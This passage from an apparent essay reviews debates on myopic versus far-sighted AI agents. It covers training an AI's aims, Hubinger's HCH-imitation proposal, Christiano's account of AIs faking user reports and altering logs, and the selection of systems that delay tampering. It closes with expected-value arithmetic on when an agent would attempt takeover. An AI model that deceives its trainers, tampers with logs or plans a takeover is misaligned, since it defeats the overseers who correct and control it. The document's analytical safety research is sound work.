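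Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to rate an action, and he would rather people did this than an agent they can't trust. He argued that small mistakes in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour worthwhile for the agent, but small mistakes in approval probably can't. He gave the example of an AI that went round in circles in a boat-racing game, which a person rating each action would not have approved of. Ngo answered that a person who gives rewards can also penalise behaviour they notice and dislike.

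They agreed that myopic training probably wouldn't produce an agent that thinks only about the immediate future. Shah valued it for the behaviour it rewards, whatever aims the agent ends up with. Myopic training helps against an agent that would otherwise learn to do harm because harm earned reward, but much less against one that already has a distant aim and behaves well to protect it.

### How a longer horizon could arise

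*Non-myopia stories* uses the running example of an AI that collects stamps and gets a reward each evening for that day's stamps. If it cares only about today's reward, it is episodically myopic. The post gives several reasons why it might start to care about tomorrow's stamps.

Training may favour simple goals, and "maximise stamps" is simpler than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm today". This argument seems weaker for a one-step agent, because "maximise the next reward" needs no clock and isn't obviously more complicated than "maximise all future rewards". In another forum discussion, one participant suggested that an agent which learns to discount later rewards within an episode might keep using the same discount factor after the episode ends. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would then have a long horizon, but one with a discount factor of zero would still care only about its next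 reward.

An AI could also pick up a long horizon from a person it imitates. If someone asks a language model how a famous entrepreneur would run a business, the model might keep imitating the entrepreneur indefinitely, including their long-term plans. Engineers might also lengthen horizons by trying many training settings and keeping whichever produces the best results over several months. This resembles the population-based training that sometimes led Krueger and colleagues' learners to cooperate with their future selves. The post describes selection by engineers as fairly weak and leaves open whether it would be enough.

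Training might also lengthen an AI's horizon because doing so raises its immediate reward. Suppose the stamp collector has come to care only about today's blue stamps. It passes up good red ones and so earns less reward than it could. If it also cared about all future blue stamps, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training, so that training wouldn't change its aim and it could pursue blue stamps later. This would raise its reward today. Training could instead correct its aim, but the post suggests that lengthening its horizon might be easier.

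Christiano has similarly argued that if an AI understands its training, a very wide range of long-term goals would give it a reason to earn a high reward now, while very few short-term goals would, apart from earning that reward. He estimated a chance of about 25% that this becomes a serious problem, early enough to matter and hard to fix by simple means. Cohen and Hutter's doubt about planners inside imitators applies here too, because a fixed habit of collecting every stamp would earn just as much reward.

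There is little evidence for any of these routes. The post's author initially knew of no experiment in which a longer horizon had appeared without a second training loop that selects among models. A reader then pointed out that Krueger and colleagues had seen this happen in Q-learning. One commenter guessed that the preference for simple goals was the most likely route and deception the second least likely.

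A trained system also might not maximise anything. Another commenter expected the stamp collector to end up with a set of habits that had brought in stamps before. A critic replied that an AI that plans would do better, because it can change its behaviour after one new piece of information, while habits need many more rewards to change. Habits may be enough for familiar work, but the one-step takeover seems to need a planner, because a system could hardly acquire the habit of taking over without having done so before.

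### Long-range work from a short-range aim

Developers who want a short-sighted AI may therefore have to make a special effort to get one, and they are unlikely to do so unless it is useful. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2021) argues that an AI that cares only about its next action could do all the powerful things people might want from an advanced AI. Its goal could be to make that action as close as possible to what some far-sighted and trustworthy process would do.

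His example of such a process is HCH, an imaginary organisation in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. If HCH would answer a question with a ten-year plan, the AI would have to reason about all ten years to work out the plan. But it would write the plan because HCH would, and it would not care whether anyone carried it out.

Unlike the one-step agent in the takeover argument, Hubinger's AI has a goal about the output it sends rather than the observation that comes back, so it would gain nothing by seizing control of its next observation. Hubinger also thinks that a goal defined over actions removes the AI's reason to gather computing power for better imitations, but he says designers would have to make sure it didn't start other agents that plan ahead. He considers such problems fairly easy and cites LCDT as a proof that they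 are solvable, although LCDT may not stop an agent from starting a helper that its model treats as an ordinary program.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how a myopic system could design nanotechnology, whose parts would have to produce the right effects over hours and days. He argued that such work is far-sighted even if the components doing it look short-sighted, and compared them to a computer's transistors, which have no models of the future. He endorsed another commenter's summary that an AI whose plans reliably achieve chosen distant effects must have reasoned about distant effects.

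Hubinger agreed with the summary. He claimed that an AI can reason about the distant future without caring about it. One-step AIXI is an example, since its models can describe centuries but only the next reward affects its choice. Yudkowsky's point about the work therefore doesn't rule out a short-sighted AI that does long-range work, but it does mean that such an AI would already have most of what a dangerous planner needs, apart from the motive.

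A commenter who tried to speak for Yudkowsky argued that an AI that accurately imitates a far-sighted process also copies any deception the process would engage in. The commenter added that an imitation too rough to copy the deception would probably lose the ability to plan as well, because planning and deception rely on the same kind of reasoning. Hubinger replied that people should choose a process that wouldn't deceive them, such as HCH. They would need an AI to imitate HCH because running it directly would be far too slow.

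Yudkowsky doubted that the imitation would be good enough. He expected accurate copies of a trustworthy person to arrive many years too late, and rough copies to kill us if people relied on them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted that an AI that merely behaves like a trustworthy person isn't safe, since it may have a different goal that produces similar behaviour.

Ngo then asked why an AI trained to imitate HCH wouldn't adopt HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger, who was defending short-sighted AI, agreed that imitation training alone would probably not produce the goal he wanted. His plan depended on tools that could inspect a network early in training, before it was capable of deception, and confirm that it was myopic. He expected these tools to be the hardest part.

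### Engineers and chief executives

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that short-sighted AI will be useful enough to keep far-sighted AI in check. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have a decisive advantage.

Their main reason is that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one predicts. A sophisticated weather model easily beats simple rules for tomorrow's weather but does hardly any better for a date months away. They expect the same in business and politics, where strategies depend on the future behavior of many other people. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who later ran large companies scored lower on average than men who became doctors.

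Critics found this unconvincing. One pointed out that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, can keep growing for a very long time, so careful planning could remain useful. Another argued that some chief executives are consistently better than others, and that their high pay suggests their abilities matter a great deal. Tests taken by army recruits may not measure those abilities well.

Barak and Edelman also expect training over long horizons to be difficult. If every action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance per action, an agent gets through 100 actions about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts. They wrote when reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games, but developers have since used it to train language models such as o3,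 so the difficulty has turned out to be smaller than it looked.

They count goals such as winning a chess game or designing a bridge as short-term. Many of their short-term AIs would be episodically myopic, with horizons much longer than one step. They claim that such systems can't by design have long-term goals, but concede that training might produce one by accident.

One of their examples is an AI that writes software and also the tests for its own future work. It could accept a low reward for writing a faulty test that its later work would easily pass. Barak and Edelman consider this worry unfounded because training rewards each task separately. But Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learners sometimes gave up immediate reward to help themselves later, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the reward.

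Barak and Edelman may be right about the two companies, but they assume that short-term AIs will remain on the side of the people who use them. The takeover argument is a problem for that assumption, because a one-step agent that started a far-sighted helper would itself have created those people's opponent.

### Training out short-term cheating

In *Mechanism 1*, a reply to the essay, Christiano describes how developers could lengthen their systems' horizons without meaning to. In his example, a business trains an AI to write code. The business could judge the code just by reading it, but it gets better results by running the code and checking what users say in the first hour. The AI then has an incentive to make that hour look good, even if this means faking user reports or altering logs.

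Suppose the business discovers the tampering a month later and adds these cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that people will discover within about a month. In the second case, training has given it a reason to think about what people will find out long after the task is finished. If the business repeats this with problems it discovers after a year, the AI's horizon could get even longer.

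The same thing can happen by selection alone. Christiano imagines that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The short-term systems tamper whenever doing so benefits them immediately, so people catch them and stop using them. To take an invented rate, suppose each round of checks removes 90% of the short-term systems and none of the long-term ones. The share of remaining systems with long-term goals would then be 34% after one round, 84% after two, and 98% after three.

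The clumsy early attempts of one-step agents are a useful warning. But if people respond only by removing whatever they catch, they may be left with systems that can delay their attempts.

Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance of serious tampering problems if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. Edelman replied that companies would have strong reasons to fix the cause, since a dishonest AI, like a dishonest employee, harms the business that uses it. Systems would also have to hide their tampering almost perfectly to avoid detection. Another commenter expected businesses to choose whatever made the visible problem go away, and compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. Christiano thought researchers could probably test whether a model had stopped tampering altogether or was waiting for a decisive opportunity, but might not agree in time.

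### What language models give up for later words

Language models first learn to predict one token at a time, so researchers have asked whether they would make a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. Barak and Edelman consider a model that writes "blah" over and over. The first few are very unlikely, but after about ten, another "blah" is almost certain. If each of the first ten adds 15 bits of log loss, each later one adds 0.01 bits, and ordinary text adds 3 bits per word, the repetition has the lower total loss from 51 words onwards. GPT-3 did not write this way, which is what we would expect from a system that had learned to predict each word of human text separately.

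An early proposal for a more careful test came from another forum discussion. A model chooses between two phrases labelled A and B, one of which contains an offensive word. In one version it only has to name the letter, while in the other it expects to repeat the whole phrase afterwards. If it avoids the offensive option more often in the second version, it might be choosing the letter to influence what it says later. The test uses neutral labels because even a short-sighted model may avoid an offensive word if that is the first word it has to say.

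A critic doubted that the result would show anything about the model's horizon, and compared three models. Developers give the first an instruction that describes a conversation with an inoffensive AI. They train the second to imitate the first without the instruction. They train the third by rewarding it at the end of each conversation if it has said nothing offensive. All three would probably avoid the letter that leads to the offensive phrase. The first could do so just by predicting accurately, because an inoffensive AI would be unlikely to pick that letter. The critic thought people should call all three myopic or none of them.

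The researcher behind the test replied that training on whole answers made a longer horizon a more likely explanation for the third model, and perhaps for the second, but accepted that inspecting the models' internal reasoning would be better if suitable tools existed. Avoiding an offensive word later can be part of predicting the next token well, so this is a testable case of Ngo's ambiguity.

Whether a more recent model is a one-step agent depends on what counts as a step. Developers often reward a language model for a whole answer, which encourages it to choose early words for the sake of later ones. If the whole answer counts as one action, the model could still be a one-step agent. It would have a longer horizon only if it accepted a lower reward for one answer to get a higher reward for a later one.

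In experiments with o3 in 2026, Højmark and colleagues found growing sensitivity to what graders reward, but they didn't measure how far into the future that sensitivity extended. Their method might be adapted to measure this. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader scores every answer separately, and another that it scores the total over 20 answers. Then they could offer both copies a chance to write a worse first answer that would make the next 19 easier. If only the second copy accepted, the model's horizon would seem to depend on what it believed about the grader. If both accepted, that would suggest a longer-term aim.

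### AIs that are cheap to satisfy

If some AIs have limited, short-term wants, Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy those wants by default might remove both their reason to take over and the appeal of a bribe. How well this works depends on how far into the future their wants extend.

Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 per step, developers reliably give 0.999, and a takeover attempt has a 99% chance of securing the maximum but yields nothing if it fails. A one-step agent prefers the developers' reward and would never give it up to prepare for a later takeover. An agent with a horizon of a million steps also prefers the developers' reward to an immediate takeover. But if it could raise its chance of success to 99.99% by giving up all reward for ten steps, it would do so, because its expected total reward would be about 890 higher than if it never attempted a takeover.

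Developers could therefore satisfy a one-step agent as long as they kept its chances of a successful takeover below 99.9%. They would also have to stop the far-sighted agent from improving those chances. They couldn't tell which agent they had by paying it, because both would accept the money and work normally until an opportunity came.
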